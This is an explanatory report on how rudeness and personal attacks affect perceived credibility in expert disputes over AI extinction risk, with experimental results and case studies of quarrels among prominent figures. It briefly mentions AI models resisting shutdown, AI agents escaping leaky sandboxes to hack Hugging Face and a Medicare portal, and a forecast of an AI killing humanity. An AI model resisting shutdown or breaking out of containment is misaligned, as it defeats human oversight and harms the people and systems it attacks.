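# Incivility and credibility in public expert disputes over AI risk

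## What counts as incivility, and how credibility is measured

Some experts take seriously the existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), while others find it far-fetched. The two camps argue in interviews, on social media and before audiences, and they sometimes insult one another. Few people watching can check the technical arguments, so they have to decide whom to trust, and an expert's tone is one of the few things they can judge without training.

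Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) write in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* that readers who cannot work out what is true ask "whom to believe" instead. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on how rudeness affects whom readers believe. Most of these experiments concern vaccines, food, climate or politics, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

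### Incivility, disagreement and personal attack

Incivility is an unnecessarily disrespectful tone, as in insults, name-calling or ridicule. Disagreement and harsh criticism are not uncivil in themselves. Two experts can contradict each other on every point and stay courteous, and a reviewer can call an experiment worthless as evidence, and explain why, without insulting anyone. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, König and Jucks (2019) give the same complaint in neutral language ("a series of methodological mistakes") and in aggressive language ("a series of really dumb methodological mistakes").

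Researchers differ a lot in how rude they make their materials. Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues, in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), wrote a newspaper article about two education researchers who argue over a vocabulary program. They made one version uncivil by changing verbs and adding adverbs, so a man who "replied" in the civil version "retorted aggressively" in the other. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, used swear words, direct insults and capital letters, which is much closer to a fight on social media. Audiences also differ in what they consider uncivil. Most people find slurs and threats very uncivil, but they disagree about interruptions and attacks on character.

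Tkotz and colleagues called their comparison group "neutral" and not "civil", because a scientific exchange can be civil without any expression of esteem. Experiments with a neutral comparison group measure how much credibility an expert loses by being rude, but not how much the expert might gain by being gracious.

A personal attack, or *ad hominem*, is a matter of content and not of tone: it criticises the person who makes a claim instead of the evidence for it. It can be politely worded. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper reporting that an AI model resisted shutdown in 3 of 25 tests. A critic could respond in any of these four (invented) ways:

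| | About the evidence | About the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | "Three cases in 25 are too few to support the conclusion, and the paper has no comparison model." | "The author owns shares in a company that sells safety tests, and readers should keep that in mind." |
| **Rude** | "Three cases in 25? This is a garbage experiment and the conclusion is a joke." | "She is a greedy fraud who scares people so that they buy her safety tests." |

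Both remarks in the right-hand column are motive accusations, meaning personal attacks accusing someone of holding a view for money, power or publicity. Brooks and Geer (2007), in *Beyond Negativity*, similarly separated negative from positive election campaign messages, civil from uncivil ones, and messages about issues from messages about a candidate's traits. For science, Nowak and Krämer, in *When the public disagrees*, compared neutral comments on an expert's post with negative factual comments and negative emotional ones. Without such distinctions, an experiment's results are hard to interpret. If one group sees an insulting criticism and the other sees no criticism, the insult or the criticism could equally well explain any difference between the groups.

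*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) lists these kinds of personal attack: direct abuse, suspicion about motives, and the *tu quoque* ("you too") charge that a person's words contradict each other or his actions. In a dispute about AI, a critic might call a researcher a fool, say that he warns of extinction to attract investors, or point out that he builds the very systems he warns about.

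A personal attack, which textbooks often list as a fallacy, is fallacious only when the person's character has no bearing on the issue. An expert's character often does. Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues retell an example in which a divorce lawyer predicts a criminal's sentence and adds that, as a lawyer, he knows these things. His friend objects that the lawyer doesn't practice criminal law and asks why anyone should believe him. The objection is a personal attack, but it is also fair because the prediction rested on the lawyer's authority.

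Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, make the same argument about misconduct, conflicts of interest and incompetence in scientists. In their materials, a fictitious Dr. Martinez claims that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group, which is a criticism of the evidence. Others read that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, that many colleagues think him sloppy, or that he fabricated data in an earlier paper. These personal criticisms contain no rude words, and they are useful to a reader who cannot check the data, so it would be a mistake to treat all personal criticism as bad manners.

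### Attacker, target and bystander

The attacker is the expert who attacks another expert, the target. Bystanders are experts or institutions that take no part in the dispute but that the audience may judge by it, such as AI researchers as a group, a university, or science in general. An insult could damage the attacker's credibility but not the target's, or the reverse, or it could lower the standing of the whole field, so researchers have to ask about each separately.

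When both sides in a quarrel are rude, it is hard to separate the penalty for attacking from the damage from being attacked. Both men in the article by Tkotz and colleagues were rude, and participants gave the pair one joint rating, so a lower rating could reflect either effect or both.

### Trustworthiness, message credibility and persuasion

Studies of credibility measure at least three things. Trustworthiness is an audience's rating of the expert's expertise, integrity and benevolence. Message credibility is how far the audience believes the information, rather than the person giving it. König and Jucks, for example, asked participants how far they agreed with three statements, including "The provided information was believable." Persuasion is a change in the audience's attitudes or intentions. Schmid and Werner asked people what they thought of a vaccine against an invented disease, and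 whether they would get vaccinated, before and after they read an online argument.

A result on one of these may not hold for the others. In another experiment, *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) found that participants trusted a speaker less when he was a lobbyist but believed his information just as much. Tkotz and colleagues found that incivility lowered perceived trustworthiness but did not change opinions about the vocabulary program. Schmid and Werner likewise found that hostility reduced a speaker's apparent competence far more than his persuasiveness.

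Such gaps have two ordinary causes. Readers can judge a claim by what they already know, whatever they think of the speaker. And when they do rely on the speaker, a change in trust only partly carries over to their attitudes. Suppose an insult lowers trust by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average), and each full standard deviation of change in trust moves attitudes by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the insult affects attitudes only through trust, it moves them by a tenth of a standard deviation, which most experiments are too small to detect. Incivility can therefore damage a speaker's reputation while barely changing the public's beliefs.

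### The Muenster inventory

Several of these researchers measure trustworthiness with the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). Hendriks and colleagues built it for judging an unfamiliar expert on very little information, such as a single blog post. For each of 14 word pairs, participants rate the expert on a 7-point scale that runs from one word to the other. The researcher then averages the ratings within each of three dimensions.

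| Dimension | What it covers | Word pairs (positive word only) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knowledge and training | competent, intelligent, well educated, professional, experienced, qualified |
| Integrity | Honesty and adherence to the standards of science | sincere, honest, just, fair |
| Benevolence | Concern for other people and society | moral, ethical, responsible, considerate |

Hendriks and colleagues started with 18 pairs. In their first study, 237 people read a made-up blog post by a scientist about a drug to enhance mental performance and rated him. A factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers rise and fall together, sorted the pairs into the three groups. A second study with 345 students confirmed the grouping and reduced the list to 14. "Reliable–unreliable" was dropped because it belonged to more than one group.

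The third study is the most useful for thinking about accusations. Its 137 participants read short descriptions of six possible authors of a blog post and rated each. One was a neurologist who, according to colleagues, had withheld findings that contradicted his earlier results. He scored 2.40 out of 7 for integrity, but also only 2.51 for benevolence, though nothing in the description concerned his goodwill. He scored 4.75 for expertise, against 5.90 for a neurologist who had pledged to publish all his data. A neurologist accused of releasing a drug for profit without enough research on its side effects scored about the same on expertise and integrity, but lower on benevolence, at 1.88. People do distinguish between the dimensions, then, but a charge against someone's character lowers ratings of both integrity and benevolence, and to some extent expertise. An accusation about an AI researcher's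 motives would plausibly have the same effect, although these participants read the charges as background information and did not hear them from an angry rival.

The inventory records only how trustworthy an expert seems, and Hendriks and colleagues left open how well that predicts actual trust, such as following the expert's advice. Their participants were also mostly young, well-educated German women. The items "professional" and "considerate" come close to describing manners, which creates a problem specific to research on rudeness. An audience may rate an expert who swears at a colleague lower on both simply because it noticed the swearing, even if it believes him as much as before.

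### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments use a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees one version and researchers compare the groups. In Schmid and Werner's first experiment, 521 American adults read an exchange on a fictitious social media platform between a person spreading misinformation about a vaccine and an advocate for science. Each speaker was either hostile or neutral, making four versions, and software randomly assigned each participant to one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior opinions and everything else, so a difference in their later answers comes either from the tone or from chance.

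Barnes and colleagues used a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees several versions. Every student rated twelve claims by scientists, six on their own and six followed by an attack, each of a different kind. This design collects more data from each person, but it also lets participants notice the contrast and guess the study's purpose, so Barnes and colleagues mixed in twelve irrelevant claims.

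Preregistration means filing a dated public plan of the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, so that researchers cannot try many analyses and report the one that worked. This safeguard applies only to what the plan covers. Schmid and Werner preregistered all four of their experiments, including the main comparisons, but not the analyses that pooled the experiments.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, an insult might make a speaker seem less competent, and that impression might make him less persuasive. Randomly assigning participants to see the insult can show that it lowers the speaker's perceived competence, but not that this lower perceived competence makes him less persuasive, because researchers can't randomly assign participants' opinions of his competence.

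To compare results across different rating scales, researchers use an effect size. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose that readers of a neutral criticism rate the critic's integrity at 3.6 on average, that readers of a rude one rate it at 3.4, and that the standard deviation is 0.8. (The numbers are invented.) Then

$$d = \frac{3.6 - 3.4}{0.8} = 0.25$$

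If the ratings follow a bell curve in both groups, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and a *d* of 0.5, which corresponds to about 64%, is medium. For comparison, Schmid and Werner's participants rated the hostile speakers as much less polite than the neutral ones, with a *d* of around 2, or roughly 92%.

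Tkotz and colleagues designed their study to detect a medium effect. With 222 participants, a true effect of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about one time in three, so the study's finding of no change in opinions does not rule out a small shift.

Failing to find an effect is thus weak evidence that there isn't one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, which for Schmid and Werner was a *d* of 0.2 in either direction. To pass, the 90% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. An estimate of −0.10 with an interval from −0.16 to −0.04 passes, which means the effect is probably real but trivially small. The same estimate with an interval from −0.30 to 0.10 fails, and the researcher cannot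 say whether tone mattered.

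## How AI experts attack one another over risk

### Three camps

The dispute has roughly three camps. One fears that AI could cause human extinction or slip out of human control. Its best-known researchers are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune that May, he said that AI systems will have learned from human writing how to manipulate people, and so could get them to "pull levers" the systems cannot reach.

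The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who is in the same camp, argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that AI will at some point pass human-level intelligence. He writes that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just short of human level.

The second camp considers the fear of extinction unfounded. Alexander quotes one of its members, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blames recent accidents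 with AI agents on poor human design and oversight.

People in the third camp say talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead an AI ethics team at Google, lists discrimination, hateful language and fake pornography of women among these harms. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a similar complaint about computer security. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, he argued that the real danger is mundane and that the labs make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

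| | Researchers | Company heads | Commentators and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear extinction or loss of control** | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Scott Alexander (blogger), Eliezer Yudkowsky (self-taught theorist) |
| **Consider that fear unfounded** | Yann LeCun (who also has his own company, AMI Labs), Andrew Ng | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Aidan Gomez (Cohere) | Steven Pinker (psychologist), David Sacks (investor and presidential adviser) |
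| **Put present harms first** | Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru | | Zack Korman (writes on security) |

The camps overlap. Bengio worried about job losses, automated weapons and biased data for years before he spoke about extinction, and Gomez thinks the extinction scenarios are both far-fetched and an obstacle to practical policy.

### Accusations about motives and past conduct

In autumn 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks. He said they wanted to bring on strict regulation and shut down competition. This bluntly attacked the companies' motives, though Ng named no individual. In his newsletter he wrote more mildly that he feared "overhyped risks" such as extinction would help lobbyists pass rules that suppress open-source software.

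VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the argument that followed on social media. LeCun, who then worked for Meta, joked that at least one big company, his own, was "not lying about AI existential risk". But he also distanced himself from the charge of lying and criticized technology leaders' judgment instead. Some were genuinely worried, he wrote, but they were wrong and they exaggerated. He blamed an "unwarranted superiority complex", which he said made them think that they could be trusted with AI when the public could not, and that superhuman AI was very close.

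Hinton answered Ng on X, and he and LeCun also replied to each other's posts. In those weeks Bengio contributed a newspaper column about his own fears and a policy paper, written with Hinton and 22 others, which proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The men stayed friends, though someone who read only Ng's interview would not have known it. Ng posted a photo of himself at Hinton's retirement party, and LeCun posted one with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption reminding readers that people can disagree about important things and "still be good friends".

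Mitchell's criticism of Hinton, in the Associated Press report, is personal but contains no insult. She was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models, and Google later forced out Mitchell too. Mitchell called it "a privilege" that Hinton could skip over people whom AI was already harming "to worry about something farther off". Her complaint was about his priorities and his earlier silence, so it is close to a *tu quoque*. She did not dispute that AI might one day outsmart people. The report includes no answer from Hinton.

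David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made two accusations about motives. One concerned Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon anticipated suspicion and said, "This is not a marketing stunt," as quoted by Duncan (2026) in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Sacks still suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

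Sacks's second accusation was aimed at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that the requirements impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of its sales on it, while a start-up with sales of $2 million would spend all of them.

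Sacks did give an argument that does not depend on the accusation. Rules that applied to small developers would burden them whether Amodei was scheming or sincere. VandeHei and Allen counter this argument with safety advocates' view that small models are risky too, especially those that users can download and customise. They report no reply from Amodei.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three accusations against AI companies: that they talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that exclude competitors. The second accuses the companies of deliberately causing the distraction that the third camp complains about. He answers that experts without ties to the companies worry just as much, that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had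 companies. A 62-page record from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, shows Amodei discussing the danger with Yudkowsky and others.

The 2013 record is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fear to sell a product. It is much weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a person can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still favour rules that suit his company.

Alexander also makes a motive accusation of his own. After describing how Hinton and Bengio came to warn about AI, he adds in brackets that the third prizewinner, LeCun, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". The remark is civil, and readers who cannot check LeCun's arguments might reasonably want to know about his company. But Hinton, on the other side, has invested in Gomez's company. When so many people in a dispute have a stake in AI, one person's stake is weak evidence about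 who is right.

### Insults to judgment

LeCun made the plainest insults by a leading researcher in an interview with *Fortune* on 1 October 2026. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He called it "super toxic" and said its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions.

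In the same conversation, LeCun made a technical argument about an incident that July, when AI agents at OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed the sandboxes (the sealed-off environments meant to contain them), which he called "leaky and horribly designed". Anyone with access to the sandboxes could check this claim, but it supports his side less than it may seem to. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named the labs' weak grasp of security as a main reason why AI might do great harm. Both men­tion poor security, but LeCun takes it as proof that people can prevent such incidents, while the researcher takes it as a reason to worry that they won't.

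The insults to Amodei were not based on this argument. LeCun pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, and said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and being one would not show that he is wrong about AI. People who read only *Fortune*'s headline saw the insult "deluded" but not the evidence about the sandboxes.

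LeCun's charges are also in tension with one another. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that in May LeCun told people not to listen to company heads about job losses, because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. In October he said that warnings of extinction were the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The first remark was about jobs and the second about extinction, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, calling people deluded implies that they believe what they say, while accusing them of talking up their products allows that they may not.

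Amodei's defenders can sound much like his critics. In his essay rejecting the idea of a corporate plot, Alexander writes that Amodei was "anxious to the point of paranoia" at OpenAI and kept insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Alexander uses this as evidence that Amodei was sincere, while LeCun used nearly the same word to explain why people should ignore such warnings.

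Duncan, a software engineer, attacks the whole rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear thinking, many of whose members worry about AI. In his essay, he accuses the community of having fostered abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and says this matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them on AI. Like a scientist's record of fraud, such a history could affect whether to take someone's word, but it has no bearing on arguments that a reader can check. It also has little relevance to people like Hinton, who reached similar conclusions after a career in neural networks.

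### Ridicule, and whether it is personal

Experts can ridicule a claim instead of a person. In 2023 Gomez called the extinction scenarios "detached from the reality" of what AI can do, and said they rely on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". According to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the warning nonsense. The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026 centred on whether people should take ridicule of their beliefs personally.

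The dispute began on 20 September, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In another post he accused Pinker of saying, or "boosting" others who said, that those who feared AI did so only because they were male, that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy, that they were paranoid, and that people should laugh them out of the room.

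Pinker (2026) replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He declined the debate, apologised for any inadvertent offence and called his admiration for Alexander "immense". He said he had never criticised Alexander publicly, "let alone called you names". But he stood by his claim that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, starting with the story of an AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He added that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person".

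That distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer the complaint. Calling a scenario "preposterous" ridicules a claim, but saying that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid is a personal attack, even if it names nobody. Alexander complained about attacks on "us", and Pinker replied that he had never attacked "you". Alexander also objected to what Pinker had passed on from others, which raises the separate question of whether sharing an insult is also an attack.

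Alexander's letter, dated 6 October, is openly hostile, although it starts with a joking apology for the podcasters and debating societies that had descended on Pinker. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He admits that his aim in proposing the debate was not to find the truth. He says he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence, and watching him "squirm".

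Alexander nevertheless addresses Pinker's arguments before turning to Pinker's honour, and much of what he says about them concerns Pinker's record as a forecaster. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus noticed that language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, Pinker guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 did. Alexander concludes that Pinker is "just being stubborn". Criticising a forecaster's record is personal, but the record is also fair evidence about whose forecasts to trust.

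Pinker was less hostile in return. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) takes its title from a comic song about nuclear war and uses "Really? Really?" as its first heading. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker points out that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year when they published, and that it was only six weeks away when he wrote. He also says that their median dates were later. He mocks the forecast but calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire". In this report's terms, Pinker's opening mocks a claim, while Alexander attacked a person and an argument.

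The quarrel between Alexander and Pinker was more heated than their disagreement on policy. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, says that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it but not ban it. The subtitle of Pinker's letter also says that the dangers of AI are real. The two still disagree greatly about the chance of extinction. By Pinker's account, Alexander puts it between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

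### Group labels

"Doomer" is the usual label for people who fear AI will cause human extinction, and it can be an insult or a plain description depending on who uses it. People who want AI to develop quickly are called "boosters" or "accelerationists". eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, uses "doomers" as an ordinary heading, and Euronews put the same pair of labels in a headline that day. Pinker writes of "doomer scenarios" in the same letter in which he denies attacking anyone. "Cult" is harder to read as neutral. According to eNCA, the investor Marc Andreessen, Sacks and their allies use it for what they see as a well-financed doomsday movement, which they accuse of being a front for companies that want to crush rivals.

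Labels also group together people who disagree. According to Alexander, "doomer" Hinton has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also counts as a doomer, puts it at about 80%. The label also covers Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and Bengio, who told the Associated Press that he largely shared Hinton's concerns but was more optimistic, and that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. On the other side, eNCA groups LeCun with Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, and with investors who oppose regulation.

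Researchers like Mitchell, who put present harms first, do not fit either label. They also do not belong to the third group in eNCA's guide, which is made up of large companies that proceed with caution. Anyone who learned about the dispute from these labels would think it had two sides and might mistake Mitchell's criticism of Hinton for support for the accelerationists.

### How common the attacks are

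A few quotations cannot show how common incivility is in this dispute or which camp is ruder, particularly since journalists tend to quote the most heated remarks. Johnston (2026) comes closer to a count in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X (formerly Twitter) and identified dozens of accounts criticising people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

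Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some frequent posters had no known ties. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His conclusion is also an accusation about motives, although he has more evidence for it than most people who make one.

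His figures do not measure incivility. He chose the accounts because they took part in the backlash, so his count cannot be used to estimate what share of all posts about AI risk contain attacks, and it leaves out attacks by people who fear AI. He also did not sort the posts by tone. One of his nine lines is the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which attacks nobody and can be made politely. To measure incivility, a researcher would have to draw a random sample of posts from every camp and have raters who do not know which camp each post came from judge its tone separately from its content.

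## The view that incivility costs the attacker

When Yann LeCun calls Dario Amodei "completely deluded", he may damage his own reputation. On this view, people who cannot check the science take rudeness as evidence that the speaker is less honest, less well-meaning and perhaps less competent.

### Scientists who argue with each other

In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks showed participants a video of a scientific debate. They introduced the speaker as either a scientist or a lobbyist, and he used either neutral or aggressive language. He made the same criticism in both styles, but in the aggressive one he called the mistakes "really dumb".

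Participants who heard the aggressive language trusted the speaker less and believed his information less. They also found him less competent, sincere, benevolent and likable, according to Tkotz and colleagues' summary of the experiment. The lobbyist label, by contrast, lowered only trust. This is odd, because a speaker's employer is usually a better reason to doubt his facts than his aggressive language is. Perhaps participants heard the insult as part of the argument and thought that a critic who needs the word "dumb" must have a weak case.

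Tkotz and colleagues ran a subtler test with their newspaper article about two quarrelling education researchers. Besides the reporter's verbs and adverbs, only an introduction announcing a "heated debate" set the uncivil version apart. The 222 participants, all trainee teachers, gave these average ratings out of 7:

| | Neutral article | Uncivil article | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise of the two men | 5.06 | 4.79 | 0.27 |
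| Integrity | 4.76 | 4.05 | 0.65 |
| Benevolence | 4.77 | 4.05 | 0.76 |
| Practical benefit of educational research | 4.43 | 4.52 | 0.10 (not significant) |

A *d* of 0.76 means that about 70% of the time, a random reader of the neutral article would rate the men as more benevolent than a random reader of the uncivil one would, which is a large effect for a change of a few verbs and adverbs. A journalist who writes "snapped" instead of "replied" can therefore lower trust in an expert without misquoting him. Tkotz and colleagues point out that, conversely, a neutral report of a rude exchange could protect the people in it.

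The loss of perceived expertise is much less certain. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if tone had no effect, was 0.047. That is just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers also tested many other outcomes.

Rudeness also seems to have made readers judge expertise and integrity more separately. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.59 among readers of the neutral article but only 0.29 among readers of the uncivil one. Some readers of the uncivil article apparently thought that the men knew their subject but behaved badly.

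Tkotz and colleagues also asked participants why the two men disagreed. Readers of the uncivil article were much more likely to see a personal conflict (4.19 out of 7, against 2.45, a *d* of 0.97), but they agreed just as much as other readers that the men relied on different research findings. This may be why they found educational research as useful as the other readers did. Readers who thought the conflict was more personal tended to find the two men less benevolent (a correlation of −0.41).

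Because each man was also a target, experiments with a single rude scientist give a cleaner test of what an attacker loses.

### Scientists who insult the public

Shupei Yuan and John Besley, who study science communication, ran several experiments in which a scientist writes an aggressive blog post. *Does being a jerk work* (Yuan, Besley and Lou 2018) reports the two earliest, in which readers liked an aggressive scientist less but may have thought somewhat better of the message. *Talking aggressively about GMOs* (Yuan and Besley 2018) reports two later experiments on genetically modified food, with 229 and 268 participants, in which aggression lowered ratings of both the writer and the message. Readers judged aggressive men and women similarly, and a smile made the ratings worse.

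*Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles* (Yuan, 2017) provides the most detail. For the first of two experiments, Yuan wrote neutral and polite versions of a real blog post addressed to "dumb parents who do not vaccinate their children". The original blamed "STUPID parents" and their "inability to form rational thought", while the neutral version blamed their "unskeptical acceptance" of poor information. Each of 288 American parents of young children read one version.

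The second experiment had 416 participants and used a post defending genetically modified food. The aggressive title was "Anti-GMO Alarmists are Misinformed Idiots" and the neutral one was "Anti-GMO Skeptics are Misinformed". Half the participants learned that the author was Dr. Alex Johnson, a food scientist who had studied the subject for over ten years. The other half learned only that he was Mr. Alex Johnson, a father of three.

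In both experiments, readers thought less of the writer and the message when the post was aggressive. Yuan's averages imply that, compared with the neutral version, aggression lowered the writer's likability by a *d* of about 0.6 for vaccines and 1.0 for food. But readers rated likability by whether the author seemed "friendly" and "warm", so the ratings partly measured whether they had noticed the insults. Message quality is a better test, because readers rated whether the article was logical, plausible and convincing. It fell by about 0.4 for vaccines and 0.6 for food. Politeness made the writer more likable than neutral language, but it did not significantly improve ratings of the message.

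The ratings of message quality for the food post, out of 7, are striking when split by author:

| Author | Aggressive | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food scientist | 3.64 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Father of three | 4.12 | 4.78 | 5.27 |

Readers found the rude scientist less convincing than the father of three who made the same points in neutral language. The insults apparently reduced the scientist's persuasiveness more than his credentials increased it. They also seem to have reduced it about twice as much as they reduced the father's (1.38 points versus 0.66), but Yuan found that this difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

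In these experiments the scientist insults members of the public, whereas in most disputes about AI the experts insult one another. Many readers of the food post were probably among the people it called idiots, since the average participant had a slightly negative view of genetically modified food. Few readers of the vaccine post were among those it insulted, since the parents' average attitude to vaccination was 6 out of 7, but they still found the aggressive post less convincing. So readers do judge a writer more harshly for insulting somebody else, though perhaps less harshly than for insulting them.

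The results for message quality may be mixed because an aggressive writer gains something by sounding sure of himself and loses more by being insulting, and the balance varies with the text. Yuan cites older research in which speech without hedges, hesitations or polite forms was more convincing. A text-analysis program counted more words expressing certainty and power in the aggressive food post than in the other versions, but also more swearing and anger. If this explanation is right, an AI expert could keep the benefit by stating his view flatly and leaving out the insult.

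### Scientists who make jokes

Ridicule is common in the AI dispute and often funny. For *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (2025), Yeo, Freiling and colleagues played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist talking about enhanced geothermal systems, which draw energy from hot rock underground. The scientist used gentle satire, harsh satire or none.

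Listeners found the scientist more aggressive in both the gentle and the harsh satirical versions, and those who found the scientist more aggressive trusted the scientist less. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Satire and perceived trustworthiness in communicating about renewable energy*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2024) report that the loss of trust was smaller among people who found the clip funnier. Listeners found the two satirical versions about equally funny.

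People who already liked the scientist may have both laughed more and trusted the scientist more, so the experiment does not show that a better joke would have prevented the loss of trust. Still, its results fit the everyday observation that people respond well to mockery if they enjoy it and badly if they do not. This suggests that Steven Pinker's heading "Really? Really?" would damage his credibility least among readers who already think forecasts of extinction are silly.

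### Expectancy violation

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the attacker's loss. Yuan relies on expectancy violation, meaning behaviour that departs from what an audience expects of a speaker. The process has four steps:

1. The audience has an idea of how a scientist normally talks.
2. The scientist says something outside that range, such as "idiots".
3. The surprise makes people pay attention to the behaviour and judge whether it is better or worse than they expected.
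4. If it is worse, they lower their opinion of the scientist and of what he says.

Yuan tested this with a mediation analysis. In the vaccine experiment, each step from polite to neutral to aggressive raised readers' sense of violation by about 1.11 points, and each point of violation went with a drop of 0.36 points in message quality. The loss that passed through violation was therefore

$$1.11 \times 0.36 \approx 0.40$$

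points per step. Only 0.02 points remained once the analysis had accounted for violation, which is indistinguishable from zero. For likability, about 0.52 points per step passed through violation and 0.63 did not. Readers apparently had other reasons to dislike a rude writer, besides his departing from what they expected. The food experiment gave the same pattern, and Yuan and Besley also found that violation explained the losses in their two experiments.

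This support is weaker than it looks. To measure violation, Yuan asked readers, among other questions, whether the writing was "appropriate for a scientist". A reader who disliked the article would probably say no even if it did not surprise him. The analysis may partly show that people who disapproved of the article in one answer also disapproved of it in another.

A better test is to vary what people expect. Readers of the food post found the writing stranger when it came from a scientist, but this was true of all three styles, including the polite one. If expectations drive the penalty, aggression should also hurt a scientist more than a layman. On average it did, but the difference could be due to chance.

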